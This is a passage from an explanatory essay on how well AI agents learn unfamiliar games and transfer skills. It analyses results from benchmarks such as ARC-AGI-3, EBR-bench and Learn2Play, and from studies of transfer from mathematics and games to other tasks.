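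AdA is the closest pre-2025 result to what Erdil asked for, and it shows that meta-learning works in a world much richer than a regression problem. Its tasks were more novel than new levels of a game, because the rules also changed. But its body, its controls and the general form of the rules stayed the same, so it could not have played Pong. Lake and Baroni's network had the same limitation. It could learn new words quickly but failed at kinds of exercise it had not practised.

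### Agents that use a keyboard and mouse

Most recent game agents start from a model pretrained on images and language, and many play commercial games through the controls that people use. DeepMind's SIMA, from 2024, followed written instructions in 3D games. When a game was left out of its training, SIMA did almost as well in that game, on average, as a version trained on that game alone. The instructions covered simple actions that took about ten seconds, such as turning or opening a menu, so following them did not require understanding how a game worked as a whole.

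SIMA 2 followed in 2025. It is built on Google's Gemini model and can work towards longer goals. DeepMind reported that it did better than its predecessor in games it hadn't been trained on, including ASKA, a game about keeping a Viking settlement alive. But SIMA's training games included Valheim, which is also about Viking survival, so ASKA was a new game in a very familiar genre.

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance that was trained on more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games. The agent can only move the mouse, click and press keys, so data from very different games can be pooled. But this also led the model to sometimes ignore instructions about the controls. When told that the up arrow meant "jump", it might still press the space bar, because that is the jump key in so many games.

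To fix this, ByteDance randomly changed the keys during training and stated the current ones in the instructions, so the model had to read what each key did instead of relying on memory. Lake and Baroni had used the same method when they kept changing the meanings of words. The method is a good example of developers using meta-learning to correct a specific failure of transfer.

ByteDance tested the agent on four browser games that it had not trained on. It beat human newcomers at a jumping game and a flying game, and came close to them at a race and an endless-running game. It also outscored several general-purpose models in most of its tests on Doom, a first-person shooter. There are several reasons not to read too much into this:

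- The scores were each side's best, from at least five runs by the agent and at least four people.
- In two of the browser games, a test lasted only 20 seconds, which gives a person little time to learn.
- The agent received the basic rules and controls in writing.
- The games stopped while the agent was thinking.
- Its training games included plenty of races and shooters, so most of the tests used new games of known genres.

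ByteDance's clearest evidence of transfer is from Minecraft, a game its agent trained on. Adding data from other games raised the agent's success rate on Minecraft tasks from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and records of office-style computer work raised it to 72%. This is a real change from Atari networks, which often gained nothing from training on each other's games, or got worse. It does not show how the agent would do in a game it had not trained on.

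NitroGen, which researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere released around the end of 2025, learned from 40,000 hours of online video covering more than 1,000 games. Its developers used videos that show the player's button presses on the screen, so they did not have to record anyone playing. They report that pretraining raised the success rate in unseen games by up to 52% compared with training from scratch. This gain is relative, so it would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%.

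### What carries over

A 2026 study cited by Luo and colleagues partly explains these results. The researchers trained 120 versions of a game-playing model, varying its size, the amount of data and the number of game worlds. More data improved the models' performance in the worlds they trained on, while training on more worlds helped them in related worlds but only a little in distant ones.

The models also seemed to learn in two phases. Early in training they learned the interface, such as how the mouse moves the view, which helped them almost everywhere. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones. An accountant with only the first kind of learning would arrive in procurement knowing how to use the firm's computers but not how to judge a supplier. Knowing the interface is useful and probably accounts for much of SIMA's success with ten-second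 tasks, but it isn't the kind of transfer that makes the accountant's copy so valuable.

Luo and colleagues also describe several newer agents, whose results look rather different once the type of novelty is taken into account:

| Agent (2026) | Training | Test | Result | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | Several games, then extensive practice in *Honkai: Star Rail* | Two unseen side quests in *Honkai: Star Rail* | 80.0% and 83.6% of milestones | Close to new levels |
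| Game2Player | 307 hours of play in 568 environments made from web games | GameWorld, a separate benchmark | Average progress rose from 30.0% to 53.1% | New games, with unknown overlap in genre |
| A small model taught by rule-based players | Two or three browser games | An easy first task in each of two other browser games | 26 and 24 successes in 30 runs; at most 19 and 12 for rival methods | New games, probably of similar genres |

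Gamer has the highest percentages, but its test involved the easiest kind of novelty. After its first stage of training, on recorded play from several games, it scored only 34.4% and 47.9% on the same quests. The rest of the gain came after two further stages, in which it learned from about 1,000 hours of annotated play in *Honkai: Star Rail* and then practised by trial and reward. Game2Player's result is more relevant to transfer, because other researchers built the benchmark and the gain came from practice on other games. The small model's result is impressive for such a narrow range of training games. The scores on the second, longer task in each game are of little use, because success needed more steps than the test allowed and every method scored zero. Measured by progress, the small model was well ahead of its rivals in one game and slightly behind the best of them in the other.

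Few of these tests measure learning during play. Most record how well an agent does when it first plays a game, whereas Erdil and Togelius both asked about improvement with practice. REGENT, another agent in the survey, adapts to an unseen game without any change to its weights. It does this by looking up what an expert did in similar situations, so it needs recordings of an expert playing that game, and its results don't show whether it could have worked the game out for itself.

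New genres are also getting harder to find, because an agent trained on 500 popular games has seen most of what players do in popular games. A developer who wants to test it on a new genre has to leave one out of training on purpose. ByteDance's Doom result looks similar to Erdil's demonstration, but the agent had trained on other shooters, and ByteDance did not report whether the agent improved over an hour of play. A better test would remove every shooter from the training data, give the agent an hour with Doom, and plot its score minute by minute next to that of a person who had also never played a shooter.

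## How frontier models handle unfamiliar games

The agents in these experiments had all trained specifically to play games. A general-purpose frontier model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, is more like the accountant's copy starting work in procurement. It has a lot of general knowledge but, as far as outsiders can tell, no preparation for the particular task. The copy's employer would want to know how well it does on its first morning and how much it improves over the next few weeks, two measures that are easily confused. A model that scores 12 points on both its first and tenth attempts at a game has started well but learned nothing. A model that improves from 3 to 12 over the same attempts has learned much more, although its final score is the same.

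### The first attempt

Julian Togelius and his colleagues write that if a language model has not seen a game before, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*). They point out that designers build games around human intuition and common sense.

Language models have trained mainly on text, not on records of what happened in a game after each action. They can play some well-known games, but according to NYU's summary, Togelius and colleagues think these successes often depend on a harness built for the specific game. Without it, the scores drop sharply. Togelius and colleagues make an exception for programming, which they see as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback that models have practised a great deal.

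In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between people and AI models on 100 small games. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions of popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, then played each one to find faults for the model to fix. Next, 106 people each played ten of the games, with two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also got two minutes of game time.

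The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. This is an unusual sort of average. Ying and colleagues set the median person's score on each game to 100, raised any model score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very low scores than an ordinary average. Suppose a model scored 1 on a third of the games and 25 on the rest:

geometric mean = 1^(1/3) × 25^(2/3) ≈ 8.5

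The ordinary average would be 17. The models' real scores had a similar pattern. They made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games, scored between 10% and 30% of the human median on most of the others, and beat the median person on a handful of easy ones. The 8.5% figure therefore reflects erratic as well as weak performance.

Extreme novelty probably doesn't explain the low scores. People who compared clips of the adapted games with the originals found the two very similar, and the originals were popular enough that the models' training data probably included text about many of them.

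Slow reactions are a more plausible explanation for the models' poor results, but probably not the main one. The harness paused the game every second so that the model could think, and the model then planned its actions for the whole next second without seeing what happened in between. But Ying and colleagues found that the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based strategy games, which need little coordination, as they did overall. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaved.

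### When the game does not wait

Newer models do much better at games that pause until they act, but speed is still a serious problem. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 visual minigames that can run at full speed, run slowly or pause. In one, the player must enter a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. Current agents often take more than ten seconds to choose an action, so the key has moved by the time they act.

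| Condition | Minigames GPT-6 Astra passed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 9 |
| Full speed, with permission to write code | 31 |
| 64 times slower | 57 |
| Paused while the model chose an action | 75 |

Astra's full-speed results alone may understate how well it understood these games. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its pass rate from 8% to 9% at full speed, and from 58% to 66% on versions of the same games that did not need quick reactions.

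When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write code, it wrote scripts that monitored the screen and acted for it. In the keyboard game, a script found the moving keys by comparing images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. An employer might be happy with this solution, but it doesn't use the skill the minigame was designed to test.

The 75% is not a comparison with people, because the experiment does not establish how many of the minigames a person would pass. Copies of Astra built and checked the minigames, and a program with access to each game's internal state showed that the game could be solved. The experiment is valuable mainly because it changes the time available while keeping the game the same, so it can separate slowness from other weaknesses, which most commercial games cannot do.

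### Working out the rules in ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based and come without instructions. The player gets some controls and an abstract scene, and has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Rewards are rare, so a player may have to explore for a while before learning whether a guess about the goal was right.

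Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and reports that people can solve every game. Participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes per game. This is close to the practice time in the survey milestone about matching a human novice at a new computer game.

ARC Prize scores a model on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the median is 40, a model that finishes in 80 loses points because it used twice as much experience as the typical successful person. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that the model solved half the games. The median excludes people who gave up on the level, so the baseline is somewhat harder to match than the performance of everyone who tried.

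Scores on this benchmark have risen fast. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Models might have become much better at exploring, or developers might have trained them on similar games. ARC Prize does not publish the games behind these scores, so the models are unlikely to have memorised solutions. But a developer could make thousands of similar games and train a model on them, so the same doubt applies as with ARC-AGI-2.

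### Why the same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

On the day ARC Prize published Astra's score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, it also published a score of 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and automatically shortens long conversations (compaction).

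The Standard harness is like Dwarkesh Patel's example of a series of saxophone students, in which each student leaves after a short turn and the next has only the previous student's notes. With the Provider Adapter, the next student also receives the previous one's train of thought.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
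| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well with the Provider Adapter however much reasoning it used. The underlying model could evidently work out nearly all the games, and its difficulty with the Standard harness was probably in retaining what it had worked out. More reasoning mostly helped with this, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. GPT-5.6 Sol's score had been similarly sensitive to its settings.

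The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies, because all the models use the same harness. It also reflects whether a model can decide what to remember, as a new employee must. The 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, since the human players could also remember their reasoning between moves. Neither harness contained advice about particular games, so Togelius and colleagues' complaint about custom-built harnesses does not apply to either score.

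Companies have a reason to prefer the higher figure. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, citing a score of 99.9%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) notes a disclaimer that OpenAI's scores are the highest achieved at any effort level. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores is quick and good for marketing. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of effort level hardly affects Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, but changes it by 45 points with the Standard harness.

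The most important result for the dispute about learning is that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. One of the sceptics' premises was that networks need far more new experience than people, which is no longer true in these small games.

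In its notes, Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in a compressed shorthand that it made up as it went along, a little like the rules of cause and effect in Kansky and colleagues' Schema Network. That way of representing a game was built into the Schema Network, whereas Astra presumably acquired it in training. In a separate test with a harness that allowed code, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze game, extended it to cover combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so that test is weaker evidence of how Astra compares with a person.

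ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games are short, have a definite end and always respond to the same action in the same way, whereas a real supplier may accept an offer one month and reject it the next.

### Thirty attempts at a board game

A person can learn what a lever does in ten minutes, but learning a job takes weeks. In July 2026, the best evidence on longer practice was discouraging. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, the experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite in their work on AI research agents.

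In the board game Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes missions by playing cards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose it for a benchmark because it is fairly obscure and requires planning and careful play. It is also almost entirely text, so poor vision could not be the main reason for a low score. The benchmark covers the first five days of the story, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours. Models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and told them that only their last few playthroughs would count.

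Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same after 30 playthroughs as they did at the start, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player achieved. They did better than the models of a year earlier only because their starting scores were higher.

The main tactical problem was fatigue. In Earthborne Rangers, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so the cards serve as health, time and resources. A good player deals with a threatening animal before pursuing an objective, but the models often went for the objective first.

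| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models also experimented too little. A player builds a deck of 24 cards before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch AI counted 32 broad types of deck. Although the models could use four-fifths of their playthroughs for learning, they kept reusing the same few. Claude Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Claude Opus 4.1. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents had similarly stopped exploring too early.

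The models apparently had difficulty using good notes as well as writing them. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more specific guide helped more in later tests.

Epoch AI concluded that the models were still fairly limited by their training distributions, and suggested that focused training could probably improve their play. The evidence was thin in some respects, because Epoch AI had run each model one to three times and its only human reference was one experienced player's recollection of their own results.

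### One card, and a ban

Epoch AI then recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out early. They played through a text interface on the same game engine as the models, for up to ten playthroughs or 60 hours, and earned a bonus for high scores. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives. The participants came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and some already knew the game, so the average newcomer would probably do worse.

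GPT-6 Astra was released shortly afterwards. Since then, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a list of that researcher's reports.

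The card lets a player skip much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Epoch AI banned the card in September 2026 because it wanted the benchmark to measure learning in general, not whether a model can find one trick. It also checked several other leading models and found that the ban made little difference to their scores.

The ban makes sense for a benchmark, but finding the trick was still an achievement. Earlier models had used the same card without finding everything they could do with it, and the best human player relied on it too. If the accountant's copy found a legal way to halve the firm's paperwork, we wouldn't fault it for avoiding the intended difficulties. But a perfect score doesn't show whether Astra discovered the trick through practice or worked it out on first reading the card, so that has to be measured separately.

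### How to measure what practice adds

The obvious method is to subtract a model's first scores from its last ones. This can mislead, because a sensible player who knows that the early playthroughs don't count may spend them on experiments. Epoch AI therefore compares two separate sets of runs. In one, the model has eight playthroughs for practice and then two that count. In the other, it has only the two that count and has to do its best immediately:

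learning score = (best of the last two playthroughs, after eight for practice) − (best of two playthroughs, with no practice)

Suppose a model scores 12 and 14 at the end of a long run, and 7 and 9 in a short one. Its learning score is 14 − 9 = 5 objectives.

At the time of an outside audit in July 2026, models' learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of 5 objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models scored between 2 and 3. These models learn something from practice, which was not clear of any model in July. Epoch AI calls the improvement modest. The eight practice playthroughs would take an experienced person 16 to 32 hours, so a gain of 5 objectives out of 21 is useful but not spectacular. Epoch AI now runs each model only about five times per setting, so a one-objective difference between two models may mean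 little.

The human learning scores are not directly comparable with the models' scores. A person can't forget the game and replay it without practice, so Epoch AI subtracts the best of a person's first two scores from the best of their last two. If someone experiments in the first two playthroughs and scores 4 at best when they could have scored 7, their learning score is 3 objectives too high. Epoch AI reviewed the human games and saw no one disregarding their score in the early playthroughs, so this is less of a concern.

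A model can also get a low learning score because it starts near the maximum. A model that achieves 19 objectives without practice can gain at most 2 more, so the learning score is most informative alongside the model's starting level.

### The audit, and what the harness hides

Generality Labs, the company that audited EBR-bench, praised it as a game but was more critical of it as a test of continual learning. A model's weights stay fixed throughout, so it can learn only through its own notes and the summaries from compaction. The auditors found that models often left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. They thought models would learn more with a better harness.

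They suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction and giving them many more playthroughs. Epoch AI declined the first two because the benchmark is partly meant to measure how well models keep notes and cope with compaction. It had already tried runs of 18 playthroughs and dropped them because they cost a lot and added little. It accepts that models could probably learn more than the benchmark shows.

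The auditors and Epoch AI disagree about what the result should represent. An employer who plans to give an assistant a good filing system would side with the auditors, while someone who wants to know whether the assistant could set up its own would side with Epoch AI.

The harness can change the scores. In August, Epoch AI compared a setting that compacted the conversation after 250,000 tokens, or fragments of text, with one that compacted it when the model's input was about 90% full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with earlier compaction, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. These differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 of the 21 objectives, roughly as large as most frontier models' learning scores. Using the same setting for both sets of runs partly removes this problem from the learning score, but a comparison between models may still favour whichever one the setting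 suits.

### Learning rules that contradict common sense

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains in a simpler test. It uses 20 invented text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work does not. Ordinary background knowledge is useless or even misleading in these games, so an agent has to learn from what happens.

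Each game lasts five or ten episodes. The learning gain is the average of the last few scores minus the average of the first few, with all scores on a common scale. If the scores in a five-episode game are 20, 30, 40, 45 and 55, the gain is (45 + 55)/2 − (20 + 30)/2 = 25.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
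| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average of the five best human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

The leading models improved about as much as the best people. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human reached a higher peak score and that people tried more varied strategies. But the researchers selected the best people by their peak scores, which favours the humans in this comparison. Even so, the average peak of the five best people was below the peaks of Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra.

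A control experiment makes it likely that the models were using their experience. Claude Opus 5's learning gain was −5.1 when Li and colleagues wiped its memory between episodes, and +11.4 when they gave it complete records of earlier episodes. Kimi K3's gains were +0.3 and +16.9, so memory added about 16.5 points for both models.

The way agents stored that experience also mattered. Kimi K3 learned more from complete records than from any method that condensed them into lessons or rules. A summary can preserve a mistake after the evidence against it is gone. In a game about making gems, one agent saw a combination of ingredients fail and wrote itself a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Claude Opus 5, however, did slightly better with some of the condensing methods than with complete records. The best harness was OpenCode, a general tool for programming agents,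 which let the model decide when to reread its records or run a calculation. It gave Claude Opus 5 a gain of 21.3.

Half the games repeat exactly, so an agent can improve by replaying whatever worked. In the others, the characters, objects or layout change while the underlying rule stays the same. Agents could learn more slowly in these, and the slowdown tended to be larger for weaker models. Even an agent that knew the rules sometimes failed to plan with them. One worked out which guests were safe in which rooms of a haunted inn, then filled the rooms in an order that left nowhere for a later guest.

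The results from Learn2Play Bench and EBR-bench conflict less than they seem to. Finding one hidden rule over a few short episodes is much easier than learning to play a long card game well, so it should produce larger gains. *PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates how strongly the result depends on the game. An automated system revised ten small games so that better decisions would be rewarded more. After the changes, agents' average learning gains were 2.7, 14.0 and 21.9 percentage points higher than before at low, medium and high intelligence settings. The system had used a similar agent's play to guide its changes, so people might not benefit in the same way. Still, a flat learning curve may sometimes mean that there is little left to learn in the game.

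### Games that models may already know

Models can also be tested on popular games that people actually play, but they may have read about these games. Epoch AI launched SpireClimb in October 2026 to test models on Slay the Spire and its sequel, in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of enemies. Frontier models could barely win a few months before the launch, but they now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

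Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, too late for many models' training data, but it keeps the basic pattern of the original. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, by ndwang, describes the first game as one of the most popular independent games of the past decade. A model that has read years of discussion about that game has a good start in the sequel, as would a person who had played it. SpireClimb is therefore better evidence of fast progress at hard strategy than of learning from scratch.

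The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* gives the developers' figure that people win 16% of games at the lowest difficulty. That figure presumably includes many beginners, so a model that wins 90% is much better than the typical player but not necessarily better than a good one.

The Decoder also describes AgenticSTS, a harness that rebuilds the model's input for every decision instead of letting the game log grow. The agent won three games out of ten without stored memory and six with a library of tactical advice. With so few games, that difference could easily be luck. The agents that kept learning between games also reached higher difficulty levels, which is somewhat better evidence that memory helped.

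Training directly on a game still gives better results where possible. AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* reports that AlphaDefect, a system trained only on Slay the Spire 2, wins about 80% of the time at Ascension 10, a notoriously hard setting.

Pokémon has both problems, because models already know the game and the harness affects their results. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and Anthropic's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. The essay suggests that 50 hours is not far from what a ten-year-old would need, but unlike most ten-year-olds, the model had been trained on online walkthroughs. The number of steps is also a poor measure of progress between Claude models. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* notes that Claude Opus 4.7 could queue more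 button presses in a single step than earlier models could, so it may have pressed more buttons in fewer steps.

Models can also fail at familiar games. Cheng cites tests in which Astra, playing from the screen, completed 9 of 36 tasks in League of Legends and 9 of 20 longer tasks in Minecraft, although people have written an enormous amount about both games. Evidently, a model that has read about a game still needs to be able to follow what is happening on the screen and act on it.

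These difficulties would also affect the test that Togelius and colleagues propose. They want a single system to learn and win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, without previous training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. According to Popular Science, they think nobody is close to this or even seriously trying. The top 100 games are the ones most likely to be in a model's training data, and testing on a newly released sequel would only partly solve that problem. Many of the top 100 games run in real time, so a tester would have to either pause the game, which changes it, or let it run, which might mostly measure how slowly the model thinks.

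## Transfer between reasoning and work tasks

A model's skill at games, mathematics or programming is useful to an employer only if some of it carries over to other work, such as procurement. Mathematics and programming are much easier for a model to practise than procurement. If practice at mathematics also made a model better at procurement, the shortage of procurement data would matter much less.

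The basic experiment is simple. Researchers test a model on subject B, train it on subject A, and then test it on B again:

transfer = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B before training on A)

If training on mathematics raises a model's score on procurement tasks from 40 to 46, the measured transfer is 6 points, but the gain doesn't necessarily reflect a new skill. A model fresh from pretraining often rambles or gives its answer in a format the marking program can't read, and almost any further training may fix this. Researchers can check by training a second copy for the same length of time with random rewards. If that copy also gains 6 points, the mathematics didn't cause the improvement.

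Outsiders can seldom test for transfer in a frontier model, because developers usually train on many subjects at once and release only the finished product. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss what would show that skills transfer from games and code to messier tasks. Cotra points out that testing this requires knowing what a model trained on, which outsiders don't know. Suppose a new model is better than the last one at both mathematics and spreadsheets. Its scores wouldn't show whether the spreadsheet gain came from training on mathematics, which would be transfer, or from practice spreadsheets the developer bought, which would only be wider training.

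Most controlled studies therefore use small models with public weights. The researchers know exactly what training they added, but often not what data the model was pretrained on.

### Does mathematics help with other subjects?

Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 public reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Models trained by reinforcement learning carried more of their gains in mathematics over to other subjects than models trained to imitate worked solutions. Because these models also differed in size, design and data, the researchers then trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers, and another to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

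| Average score | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (four tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without the planning test | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The 51.0 is the average of the four scores that Huan and colleagues report, although their table lists the average as 60.0. The third row leaves out a planning test on which the model scored 10.7 before training and 65.4 after reinforcement learning. That test's questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so 10.7 is worse than guessing, probably because the untrained model was not answering in the expected form. Without this test, imitation hardly helped with other reasoning, while reinforcement learning still added almost 10 points. The best evidence of transfer in the experiment is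 the rise in science scores from 42.6 to 57.7 and in programming scores from 29.7 to 40.6.

Imitation may also have done less damage than it seems. One test in the last row involves judging whether a text contains made-up information, and the imitating copy scored 2.3. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the copy had probably stopped giving answers that the marking program could read. That would still be a nuisance to an employer, but it isn't the same as losing the knowledge.

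Huan and colleagues also calculate a transfer index, which is a model's average relative gain elsewhere as a percentage of its average relative gain in mathematics. This index can be misleading. A third copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, improved by only about 18% in mathematics and by about 134% on other reasoning, almost entirely because of the planning test. Its index is therefore +741.5, compared with +79.6 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, even though it did worse than that copy on both kinds of test.

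Reinforcement learning plausibly does less harm because it trains the model on answers it wrote itself, so less has to change. A model that imitates has to reproduce someone else's solution word by word, including habits of style that have nothing to do with mathematics. The researchers found that reinforcement learning mainly shifted the model's use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also shifted many irrelevant words. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from forgetting less rather than from transfer. The reinforcement-trained copy's score for following instructions barely moved, from 69.2 to 70.0, while the imitating copy's fell to 42.3.

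It is less clear what reinforcement learning adds. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training small models on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved their mathematics and programming almost as much as training them on mathematics did. Chat is unlikely to teach much mathematics, so probably the models had already learned it in pretraining and either kind of training made them use it more reliably. If so, a gain in programming after training on mathematics may also come mostly from skills the model already had.

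Transfer in the other direction was weaker. When the reward came from an automatic check of the answer, improvement on open-ended tasks levelled off regardless of the prompts. This is discouraging for office work because much of it has no single right answer.

Transfer also depends on the subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a minimum accuracy that a model should, with high probability, reach on new questions. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other subject tested, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on database queries lowered it by 4 points for mathematics, and training on other subjects always left the minimum for database queries below 13%. Actual accuracy may be higher than the minimum, so these figures are better evidence of which subjects help each other than of how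 well the models would do.

Transfer within mathematics is easier to find. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy on school word problems from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone left it at 82%. On a harder set, imitation raised accuracy from 13% to 55% and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%, so most of the gain came from imitation.

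### From simple games to mathematics

Training on games is a more demanding test of transfer, because a game like noughts and crosses contains no algebra. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight reasoning tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained to imitate a stronger model's games reached only 39.7.

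It is easy to see how poker might help. Suppose a player holds the jack, the lowest card, and the opponent bets. Calling the bet is certain to lose 2 chips and folding loses 1:

expected value of calling = 0 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −2

expected value of folding = −1

Comparing cases one by one is useful in mathematics too. GPT-4.1 classified the model's reasoning late in training and labelled 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions as case-by-case analysis. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but 28% of solutions. Both habits therefore occur in games and in mathematics, but the model could have acquired them in pretraining.

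Other results from the same experiment suggest that the games mainly brought out existing abilities. Two models that had already been post-trained gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points on the reasoning tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of noughts and crosses than a player making random moves did against the same opponent. A model with ordinary post-training won 57.6% of its games across six types of game, compared with 59.5% for the game-trained model. But the kind of practice mattered. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed, and training against a fixed opponent helped less than self-play.

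Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) included the random-reward control in *Play to Generalize*. They took a model that can read images and trained it on two games, Snake and a puzzle about how far an object has turned. Its average score on illustrated mathematics questions rose from 47.7 to 50.6. Its geometry score rose from 44.8 to 57.1, and its score on arithmetic questions about scenes of 3D objects rose from 54.9 to 81.7.

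For the control, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Snake with random moves marked as correct. Its average across the three sets of questions was 49.4, compared with 49.1 before training and 62.3 after normal Snake training, so the gain from normal training did not come just from getting used to the answer format. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates, while the turning puzzle helped more with angles and lengths. These results are good evidence of transfer, at least for spatial skills.

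The evidence for transfer to mathematics in general is much weaker. The instructions for Snake included advice that GPT-4o had written, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. With this advice, Snake training added 1.7 points to the mathematics average. Without it, the gain was 0.3 points, although scores on questions about 3D scenes still rose by more than 25 points.

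*lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that practising Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, did not improve a model's mathematics. Its score on school word problems went from 89.5 to 89.0, but the model had already had post-training and was close to the top of that test, so it had little room to improve. The results on Blocksworld, a set of planning problems about stacking blocks, are more informative. Sokoban practice raised the model's score from 9.0 to 29.5 on problems laid out in two dimensions, but its score on problems described in words went from 64.7 to 64.1. A general improvement in planning should have raised both scores, so the model may have learned mostly to read grids.

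### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Even a clear gain in a new subject doesn't show what the model has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this using a problem physicists solved centuries ago. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions at regular intervals. It learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen.

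In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and answers other questions too:

force ∝ (mass of sun × mass of planet) / distance²

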